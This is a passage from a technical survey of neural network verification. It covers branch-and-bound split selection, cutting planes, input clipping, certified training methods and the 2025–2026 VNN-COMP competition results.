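Branch and bound is also useful when the verifier stops before it has settled every case. On one handwritten-digit network, CROWN alone certified 1% of 200 images. β-CROWN certified 70.5%, in an average of 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 76.5%. SDP-FO, which uses a tighter but much slower semidefinite programming relaxation, had certified 43.4%, taking more than 20 hours per image.

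### Choosing the neuron to split

In the example network, splitting on a₁ first works better than splitting on b₁ first. If a₁ ≤ 0, then f is at least 0. If a₁ ≥ 0, the upper bound on b₁ falls from 24.5 to 22, which lowers the chord for b₁ and raises the lower bound on f to −33. One split therefore proves f > −35. If the verifier keeps the old interval for b₁, the lower bound on f for a₁ ≥ 0 is only −35.98, and the verifier has to split again.

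The BaBSR rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound, using quantities the verifier has already computed. FSB takes the neurons with the best estimates, calculates the bounds after splitting each one, and chooses the neuron with the largest improvement. As the table shows, FSB reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases on the Base network by more than half.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this to two levels. Their version for α,β-CROWN preselects 15 neurons, simulates a split on each, and then simulates another split in both resulting cases. If S₀ is the score of the first split and S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of its two cases, the total is

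S₀ + 0.5 · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

The product favours splits that make progress in both cases. Since the simulations take time, the verifier uses them only for the first five rounds, where a poor choice affects the whole search, and then returns to FSB. On six image networks, this gave an average speedup of 15% to 24% on specifications that needed splitting and turned out to be true, but the number proved rose only from 411 to 413. The gain was larger in Marabou, a verifier that previously used simpler rules. It solved 47 of the 235 problems in one set, up from 30.

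Lookahead can also show that a neuron is stable, if its input has the same sign in both simulated cases. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but consider it unsound with α-CROWN, whose bounds can become looser after a split. Their objection seems too cautious, because if each case has a sound bound, the weaker of the two holds in both cases, and the verifier can keep the old bound if it is tighter.

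Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, instead examine the point where the proof fails. Their method, DRG-BaB, finds the corner of the input box where the linear lower bound is smallest. If the real network violates the specification there, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise, relaxation errors caused the failure. For each neuron that uses its chord, the method multiplies the gap between the chord and the ReLU at that corner by the size of the neuron's coefficient. It then splits the neuron with the largest product. It ignores errors in the lower lines because the verifier can reduce them by adjusting the slopes.

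The table shows the average number of cases for this method and the two older rules, all within α,β-CROWN.

| Network | BaBSR rule | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| Handwritten digits | 911 | 996 | 651 |

FSB needed the fewest cases on all four networks, although DRG-BaB was faster on the Deep network because it doesn't simulate any splits. DRG-BaB's higher average on the Wide network comes from a few hard problems, since its median there was 4 cases, compared with 5 for BaBSR. On the example network, DRG-BaB would choose b₁, where the direct error is larger, because it doesn't account for the fact that splitting a₁ also narrows the interval for b₁.

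### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. It tightens the bound without creating new cases.

Many cutting planes use an indicator for each ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For r = ReLU(a) with a in [l, u] and indicator s, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ us and r ≤ a − l(1 − s).

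These constraints describe the ReLU exactly if s must be 0 or 1, and give the triangle relaxation if s can also take any value in between. Solvers for mixed-integer programming (MIP), which handle both integer and continuous variables, start from this relaxation and add cuts to rule out fractional solutions.

In the example network, the relaxation reaches −36.75 with an indicator of 0.875 for a₁ and 1 for b₁. But b₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ can be positive only if r₁ is positive, so whenever b₁ is active, a₁ is too. The constraint s_b ≤ s_a therefore holds for the real network and excludes the fractional solution. With the intermediate bounds unchanged, it raises the lower bound to −36.17. This is still too low to prove f > −35, but the cut remains valid in every case of a later search.

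*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which can use any linear cut involving neurons from any layers and their indicators. Each cut receives a nonnegative multiplier in the backward pass, as a split does in β-CROWN. The indicators are not part of the network, so the method uses a formula from the dual linear programme to eliminate them.

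The cuts come from a commercial MIP solver with its branching switched off. The solver runs on the CPU while the GPU carries out branch and bound, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. The verifier works on the easiest cases first, so that stronger cuts are available for the harder ones.

On the 300 CIFAR-10 specifications above, GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance:

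| Method | Base: cases | Base: seconds | Wide: cases | Wide: seconds | Deep: cases | Deep: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN with the FSB rule | 208,018 | 118 | 116,913 | 78 | 41 | 5.7 |
| MIP solver with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds | 8,523 | 336 | 2,030 | 204 | 1,364 | 77 |
| GCP-CROWN | 2,581 | 4.1 | 2,095 | 3.0 | 111 | 3.9 |

On the Deep network, GCP-CROWN used more cases than β-CROWN but was still faster. On a harder set of 30 specifications, 27 of which survived an attack, the best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11, and a 2022 version of the verifier Venus2 proved 17. GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the results table and 22 according to the text.

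BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search, so it doesn't need a MIP solver. Once the verifier has proved a case, no violation can have that combination of active and inactive neurons. In the example, proving the case with b₁ active and a₁ inactive gives the constraint s_b ≤ s_a again. A cut that only excludes a case already proved adds nothing to the search, so BICCOS tries to drop splits that the proof didn't need. A cut from the remaining splits can also rule out parts of other cases.

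*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 200 images, using the digit network for which β-CROWN had certified 70.5% of images in the earlier test. β-CROWN certified 71% of the 200 images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76%. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be certified.

### Constraints on several neurons

Multi-neuron relaxations bound the outputs of several neurons together. In the example network, the separate triangle relaxations for r₁ and r₂ allow r₁ + r₂ to reach 20.33, but the true maximum is 18. The constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 18 is therefore sound and removes points that the triangles allow. With such constraints, a verifier can prove specifications that it could not prove with the best single-neuron relaxation, although multi-neuron relaxations also have theoretical limits.

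Multi-neuron constraints are difficult to use because there are so many possible ones. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider sums and differences of d neurons, which give 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore use a score adapted from a branching rule to choose only two or three neurons from a single layer. For each combination, they compute a bound for every case of active and inactive neurons and keep the loosest, which holds in all cases.

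They added this to Marabou as a first step before its usual search and tested it on 344 robustness problems, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 problems with its standard single-neuron bounds, 301 with constraints on a few selected neurons, and 94 with constraints on nearly all neurons. Constraining nearly all neurons took too long on most networks, but on one network with products and softmax it solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 when only selected neurons were constrained.

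Multi-neuron constraints that cover a single layer are a limited form of cutting planes. On one CIFAR-10 network tested by Zhang and colleagues, MN-BaB, which combines such constraints with branch and bound, certified 35% of the images. β-CROWN, which doesn't use these constraints, certified 41.5%. GCP-CROWN, whose cuts can connect different layers, certified 47.5%.

### Splitting curved functions

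GenBaB, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, splits neurons with curved activation functions. If it splits a neuron's input z at a point s, the multiplier from β-CROWN still works with z − s in place of z. The function usually remains curved on each side of the split, so the bounds approach the true minimum as the intervals shrink but may not reach it after finitely many splits.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the output bound after each possible split. According to Shmuel and Katz, it replaces the relaxation of the split neuron and then computes the estimate from the known intervals of that layer, instead of continuing the backward pass to the input. This saves time but ignores how the neurons in the layer depend on one another. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this kind of splitting proved 59% of the specifications for a small vision Transformer with about 76,000 parameters.

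### Clipping the input region

Recomputing all intermediate bounds after every split would take too long on a large network, so implementations usually keep the bounds from the start of the search. Zhou and colleagues developed Clip-and-Verify to tighten these bounds without a new backward pass. In their example with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full update can take 10 seconds per case, while concretizing the stored linear bounds again over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

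The smaller box comes from linear constraints the verifier already has. In the case a₂ ≤ 0 of the example network, −3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 0. Since x₁ ≤ 2, this gives x₂ ≤ 1.5, and since x₂ ≥ −1, it also gives x₁ ≥ −4/3. Over this smaller box, a₁ lies in [−3.67, 5.5] instead of [−5, 7], and the bound on f is −33.

The bound on the output provides another constraint. For the whole region, the best linear bound is f ≥ −1.989x₁ − 32.773, which proves f > −35 for every input with x₁ < 1.12. The verifier only has to examine the remaining inputs, where a₁ is always positive and its ReLU is therefore stable. A second backward pass over these inputs gives f ≥ −33, which proves the claim without any split.

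In what Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, the verifier replaces the remaining region with a box around it. Complete clipping instead uses the constraints directly to tighten each selected neuron's interval. With one constraint, the verifier optimises a single multiplier. The bound is piecewise linear in that multiplier, so the verifier can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

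The table shows the total number of cases and total time for three benchmarks that use input splitting. The relaxed version clips each box after splitting it.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142,293,985 cases, 115 s | 66,412,652 cases, 98 s | 5,334,421 cases, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 cases, 281 s | 2,557,715 cases, 150 s | 1,533,068 cases, 169 s |
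| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4,440,252 cases, 1,581 s | 2,300,894 cases, 1,166 s | 2,141,288 cases, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on the first benchmark. On the third, it removed 52% but took almost twice as long as no clipping, because the extra work per case took more time than having fewer cases saved. Clipping led to only one more proved specification across the three benchmarks.

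The next table shows how many specifications each method proved on image networks, where the verifier splits neurons. The last column gives the upper limit.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

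The combination of clipping and cuts proved the most specifications on every benchmark. On the vision Transformer, clipping reduced the number of cases by nearly 45% and halved the average time, but raised the share of specifications proved only from 59% to 61%.

### Why the number of cases can still explode

Each split can turn one open case into two. If every branch of the search needs m splits before the bound is tight enough, the verifier has to settle 2ᵐ cases. Bounding a thousand times as many cases per second therefore allows only about ten more splits per branch, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

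The number of splits needed depends on how the relaxation error is distributed across neurons. In the example network, nearly all the error came from one neuron, so one or two splits removed it. Suppose 1,000 unstable neurons each contribute 0.01 to a total error of 10, and the proof requires an error below 9. If each split removes only its own neuron's error, every branch needs more than 100 splits, which gives over 2¹⁰⁰ cases. In practice, a split often tightens other neurons' intervals too, and cuts and clipping increase this effect. But certification is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, no choice of splits or cuts can keep the total work polynomial for every network.

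The number of cases can vary widely between problems. In the DRG-BaB comparison, half of the problems on the CIFAR-10 Base network needed at most 52 cases with the BaBSR rule, but the average was 63,474. The number can be large even for systems with few inputs. To prove the stability of a controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, Clip-and-Verify needed 1.1 billion cases and 22 hours with complete clipping, and 2.6 billion cases and 58 hours with relaxed clipping. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days.

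## Training networks so that their bounds are tight

Certified training chooses weights that give both good predictions and tight bounds, whereas branch and bound tightens the bounds of a network whose weights are already fixed.

### Why ordinary training gives loose bounds

The width of a weighted sum's interval is the sum of its inputs' interval widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs with weights of ±0.03, its interval is 30 times as wide as each input's, although for most real inputs the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. After a few such layers, the intervals are so wide that many ReLUs are unstable, which loosens linear bounds too. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the outputs for the training images.

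Adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains on the altered version, makes networks hard to attack but usually leaves them hard to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tried to certify ten test images for each of their adversarially trained networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tried 500 images per network. His CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255 withstood attacks on 41.6% of the test set, but the verifier proved none of the 500 images robust. For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it proved 17.4% robust at ε = 1/255.

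### Minimising an upper bound on the loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−margin_j)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Robust training should minimise the largest value of this loss over the ball, but computing that value is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the attacked image, which can only underestimate the worst case. Certified training replaces each margin with a proved lower bound, which can only overestimate it. If the resulting loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, every exponential in the sum is below 1. Every margin is then provably positive, and the image is certified.

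IBP training computes its loss from interval bounds on the margins. Gradient descent can lower this loss by shrinking the absolute values of the weights, making neurons stable, and making the output depend less on terms that cancel. In tests by Mao and colleagues on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, a network trained this way had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a strong adversarial method.

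At the start of training the intervals are too wide to be useful, so the method raises ε gradually from zero. It can also begin with the ordinary loss and shift gradually to the certified loss. The original version needed hundreds of epochs for this schedule. A 2021 method by Shi, Wang and others shortened it by choosing initial weights that keep the interval widths roughly constant from layer to layer, and by adding regularisation and batch normalisation.

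### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

CROWN-IBP computes its intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic, then uses a backward pass to get tighter bounds on the output margins. The coefficient matrices in that pass need one row per class, so with K classes a training step takes up to K times as long as an ordinary one. This is too slow for data with hundreds of classes.

Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced with auto_LiRPA, removes the factor K by treating the loss as the output node. The cross-entropy loss is ln S, with S = 1 + Σ exp(−margin_j). The backward pass starts from the single number S, so its coefficient matrices have one row regardless of the number of classes.

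The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two wrong classes have margins 2 + x and 2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 1, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 1 + 2e⁻¹ = 1.74 and a loss of at most 0.55. But the two margins cannot both be 1 for the same x. Loss fusion replaces each exponential with its chord on [1, 3], and when it adds the chords, the terms in x cancel. This gives S ≤ 1.42 and a loss of at most 0.35, which is the exact maximum.

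Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never loosens the bound if both methods start from the same bounds on the margins. (They call the computed quantity a lower bound on S, but they must mean an upper bound, since only that limits the loss from above.) In practice the starting bounds differ, because the fused method builds its chords from interval bounds on the margins, while the unfused one bounds the margins with the backward pass. This may be why Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that CROWN-IBP generally did better without loss fusion on CIFAR-10.

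The next table shows the time per epoch and the memory in the 2020 experiments, which used four graphics cards. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and WideResNet and ResNeXt are residual networks.

| Data and network | Ordinary | Intervals | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | With loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB | 56 s, 18.6 GB |
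| Tiny ImageNet, CNN-7 | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |

Fusion cut the time by 40% to 58% with only ten classes, and it made training possible with 200. Xu and colleagues could therefore report the first certified training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives their error rates.

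| Data, ε and network | Intervals: clean error | Intervals: verified error | Loss fusion: clean error | Loss fusion: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.95% | 69.56% | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNeXt | 56.32% | 70.41% | 53.85% | 68.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, WideResNet | 73.54% | 85.15% | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255, WideResNet | 84.04% | 93.87% | 83.77% | 91.27% |

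The interval results in the last row come from earlier work by another group. The verified error of 66.62% on CIFAR-10 was a record, though only slightly below the previous 66.94%. All three larger architectures tested on CIFAR-10 had higher verified errors than CNN-7. The same software also trained text classifiers.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Several groups had already found that training with tighter bounds gave worse results, contrary to what the results above suggest. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this systematically in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations and certified it at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by plotting the share of images it could certify at each ε for an ordinarily trained network, then computing the area under the curve.

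| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox treats stable neurons exactly and replaces the output of each unstable one with an interval. It is provably tighter than plain intervals. With perfect optimisation it could therefore never do worse, because it would certify every image that intervals certify on the best interval-trained network. The fault must lie in the search for weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

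One is discontinuity. In the earlier example of ReLU(z) − z, the lower bound drops abruptly when u falls below |l|, because CROWN's rule switches the lower slope from 1 to 0. A small change in the weights can trigger this switch, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Always using slope 0 would only move the jump to l = 0, where the neuron becomes stable and its lower line changes from 0 to z. hBox has a jump at the same point.

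Fast-Lin's bounds have no jumps, because its slope u/(u − l) changes smoothly to 0 or 1 as the neuron becomes stable. But they are sensitive to the weights, because each slope is a ratio of bounds that depend on all the earlier weights, and the backward pass multiplies these ratios from layer to layer. The loss can therefore curve sharply, and a gradient step may not reduce it as predicted. Interval bounds are also continuous and are much less sensitive. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the other relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse.

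This can be reconciled with the success of CROWN-IBP, because the method in their table uses linear bounds throughout, whereas the original CROWN-IBP moves gradually to interval bounds as ε rises. CROWN-IBP's advantage over training with interval bounds alone also depends on the setting. When Mao and colleagues retuned both methods with loss fusion, CROWN-IBP's verified accuracy was 2.3 points higher on Tiny ImageNet but 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

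In response to the paradox, Balauca, Müller and others proposed in 2024 to smooth the loss with Gaussian noise so that tight relaxations become easier to optimise. Mao and colleagues mention this work but still consider intervals the most effective choice. The looseness of the interval relaxation matters less because it also depends on the network, and training with intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are close to exact. However, this training severely restricts the weights, which makes the networks less accurate on ordinary images.

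### Bounding part of the region or mixing in an attack

Recent methods relax this restriction by no longer requiring the training loss to be an upper bound. SABR first runs an attack to find an input with high loss. It then draws a small box around that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball, and propagates intervals for this box only.

The example network shows why this helps. Its true minimum is −33, at (2, 1.5), and the interval bound for the whole region of radius 2 is −56. A box of radius 0.2 that contains the minimum covers x₁ in [1.6, 2] and x₂ in [1.3, 1.7]. The interval bound for this box is −36.6, which is much closer to the true minimum. But in general, the worst input may lie outside the small box, so the box's bound may not be valid for the whole region.

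MTL-IBP mixes two losses instead:

(1 − w) × loss at the attacked image + w × interval loss.

This is adversarial training when w = 0 and IBP training when w = 1. CC-IBP is similar but mixes the margins before computing the loss. On the example network with w = 0.1, mixing −33 and −56 gives −35.3. The best weight can be very small. For example, De Palma used 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. TAPS uses intervals for the early layers of a network and an attack for the later ones, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

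None of this affects the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training. But these networks no longer have tight interval bounds, so the verifier usually needs branch and bound. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 1,585 hours for their SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. These figures give a saving of six to seven times, although Kaulen and colleagues describe it as more than tenfold.

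### What fair tuning changed

Researchers had usually compared new training methods with published results for older ones, even though the training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning differed. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library, CTBench, and tuned them all systematically. They also corrected errors in earlier code for batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over the current batch. Some implementations had changed these averages in the middle of a training step.

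The table gives clean accuracy followed by verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | ε = 2/255, published | ε = 2/255, retuned | ε = 8/255, published | ε = 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
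| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 |

At the small radius, the newer methods keep a clear lead. At the large radius, retuning reduced MTL-IBP's advantage over plain intervals in verified accuracy from 0.47 points to 0.13, although MTL-IBP is still nearly six points more accurate on unaltered images.

The radius also determines how much the weights need restricting. Mao and colleagues found that the best networks at small radii had the loosest interval bounds, but they found no such pattern at large radii. Certified training methods also tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3, all six methods failed on 452 of 10,000 digits, although they would have shared almost no failures if their failures were independent.

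Retuning for verified accuracy lowered the clean accuracy of three methods at ε = 2/255, so a single pair of clean and verified accuracies can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for the full range of best trade-offs between the two, with 300 training runs for each method and setting. The older methods improved again, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at ε = 2/255. Part of the reason was that recent work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one. At ε = 8/255, all the methods performed broadly similarly, and even plain IBP provided some of the best trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

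They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, their CIFAR-10 results were always worse. De Palma says he also tuned on the evaluation data, as earlier work did. Published accuracies in this field are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Verified and clean accuracy in 2026

The best recent results come from distillation, in which a network learns partly from the outputs of another network, its teacher. Here the teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same size. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains the student to give the same class probabilities for the attacked image as the teacher gives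 for the original. Both methods add an interval loss to keep the student verifiable.

The table shows AD-CERT's results alongside the clean accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained from ordinary training of the same architecture. The attack column gives the upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

| Data and ε | Ordinary training: clean | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: attack found nothing | AD-CERT: verified |
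|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy among ReLU networks in all five settings, but some of the margins are tiny. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it leads by 0.01 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it leads CC-Dist by 0.32 points, which is less than the 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points from De Palma's repeated runs of CC-Dist. The comparison also omits the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, who report gains of about two points for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, probably enough to put it ahead of AD-CERT there.

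CC-Dist gives up less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it averages 81.59% clean and 64.43% verified accuracy. On downscaled ImageNet, it averages 28.62% clean and 14.12% verified, compared with 16.23% and 8.73% for Xu and colleagues' 2020 network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change, has the best result in the comparison, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% verified accuracy.

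Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point on the digits, and at ε = 2/255 by about 8 points on Tiny ImageNet and 12 on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255 the drop is nearly 38 points, and the certified network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs. AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy in that setting, so about 18 of the 38 points are lost in making the network resist attacks, and the other 20 in making it verifiable. A better verifier could not recover those 20 points, because this network's verified accuracy is only 0.85 points below the upper limit set by attacks.

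## What the tools have certified

The broadest evidence of what verifiers can prove comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on the same problems and under the same time limits.

### Instances, points and hardware

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Research groups and companies propose the benchmarks and set the time limits. The rules limit the total to six hours per benchmark, although two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

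A tool earns 10 points for proving a true specification or finding a counterexample to a false one. It earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for finishing early. On each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest total any tool reached and multiply by 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

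For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample, and if it is valid, the tool that claimed the proof loses the points. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised when no tool finds a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) credits a tool called SobolBox with 54 proofs on a benchmark about power grids. SobolBox estimates a network's extreme outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound.

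Each team chooses one of three rented machines of equal cost. Two have a graphics card, with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and the third has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card. α,β-CROWN ran on the 24 GB card in both 2025 and 2026. Teams may use different settings for each benchmark, but must fix them before the organisers release the final test instances.

### Results in 2025

Seven tools competed on 16 regular-track benchmarks and nine extended-track benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, with and without a small tolerance for rounding when they checked counterexamples. The scores and counts below use the tolerance.

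α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 points in the regular track, the highest possible total, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,360 and PyRAT with 1,219. It had the best result alone on eight benchmarks and shared first place on the other eight. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The table shows its results on 11 benchmarks from both tracks. No tool did better on any of them.

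| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | State of two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | Numerical code of a sentence | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Sensor readings from an aircraft part | 39 | 23 | 0 |
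| nn4sys | Mixed | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Inputs to database and video-streaming software | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| metaroom | Convolutional | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixels, as a camera moves very slightly | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| cora | Fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | Pixels | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| cifar100 | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Pixels | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| tinyimagenet | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Pixels | 137 | 38 | 25 |
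| vit | Vision Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| vggnet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1 to 15 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

All 124 unsolved instances in the regular track come from four image benchmarks: cifar100, cora, tinyimagenet and metaroom. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved 606 of 749 instances, and more than half of its failures were on the vision Transformers.

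Its lead was largest on benchmarks with unusual architectures or many unstable neurons. On nn4sys it proved 194 specifications, compared with 120 for the next tool, NeuralSAT. On relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function it computes, it solved 171 of 220 instances, while PyRAT solved 77.

The only benchmark on which another tool beat α,β-CROWN was yolo, which uses a small object detector. NNV reported proofs for 71 of the 72 specifications, and α,β-CROWN proved 61. However, one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and on cifar100 the organisers counted 19 of its 190 reported proofs as wrong. Some of its 71 results on yolo may therefore not be proofs.

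The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to certify. VGG-16, the network in vggnet16, has over 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision Transformers. Yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance and left 75 of the 200 Transformer instances unsolved. When only a few pixels can change, most neurons in the early layers stay constant, which keeps the bounds tight.

A high success rate can also mean that a network is fragile. α,β-CROWN solved 43 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, all by finding counterexamples. On safeNLP it refuted more specifications than it proved. Attacks find many of these counterexamples before the verifier computes any linear bounds, so the number of solved instances overstates what the bounds contribute.

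### Lisbon, July 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks, partly because the participants voted to add seven of the previous year's extended benchmarks, including vggnet16, vit and yolo. The two tracks together had 3,618 instances on 553 networks, with time limits totalling 147.5 hours. The table gives the final places from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, next to the official places from 2025. Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can take.

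| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver combined with bounds on the network | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 4 | 6 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 7 |
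| n2v | Star sets | – | 8 |
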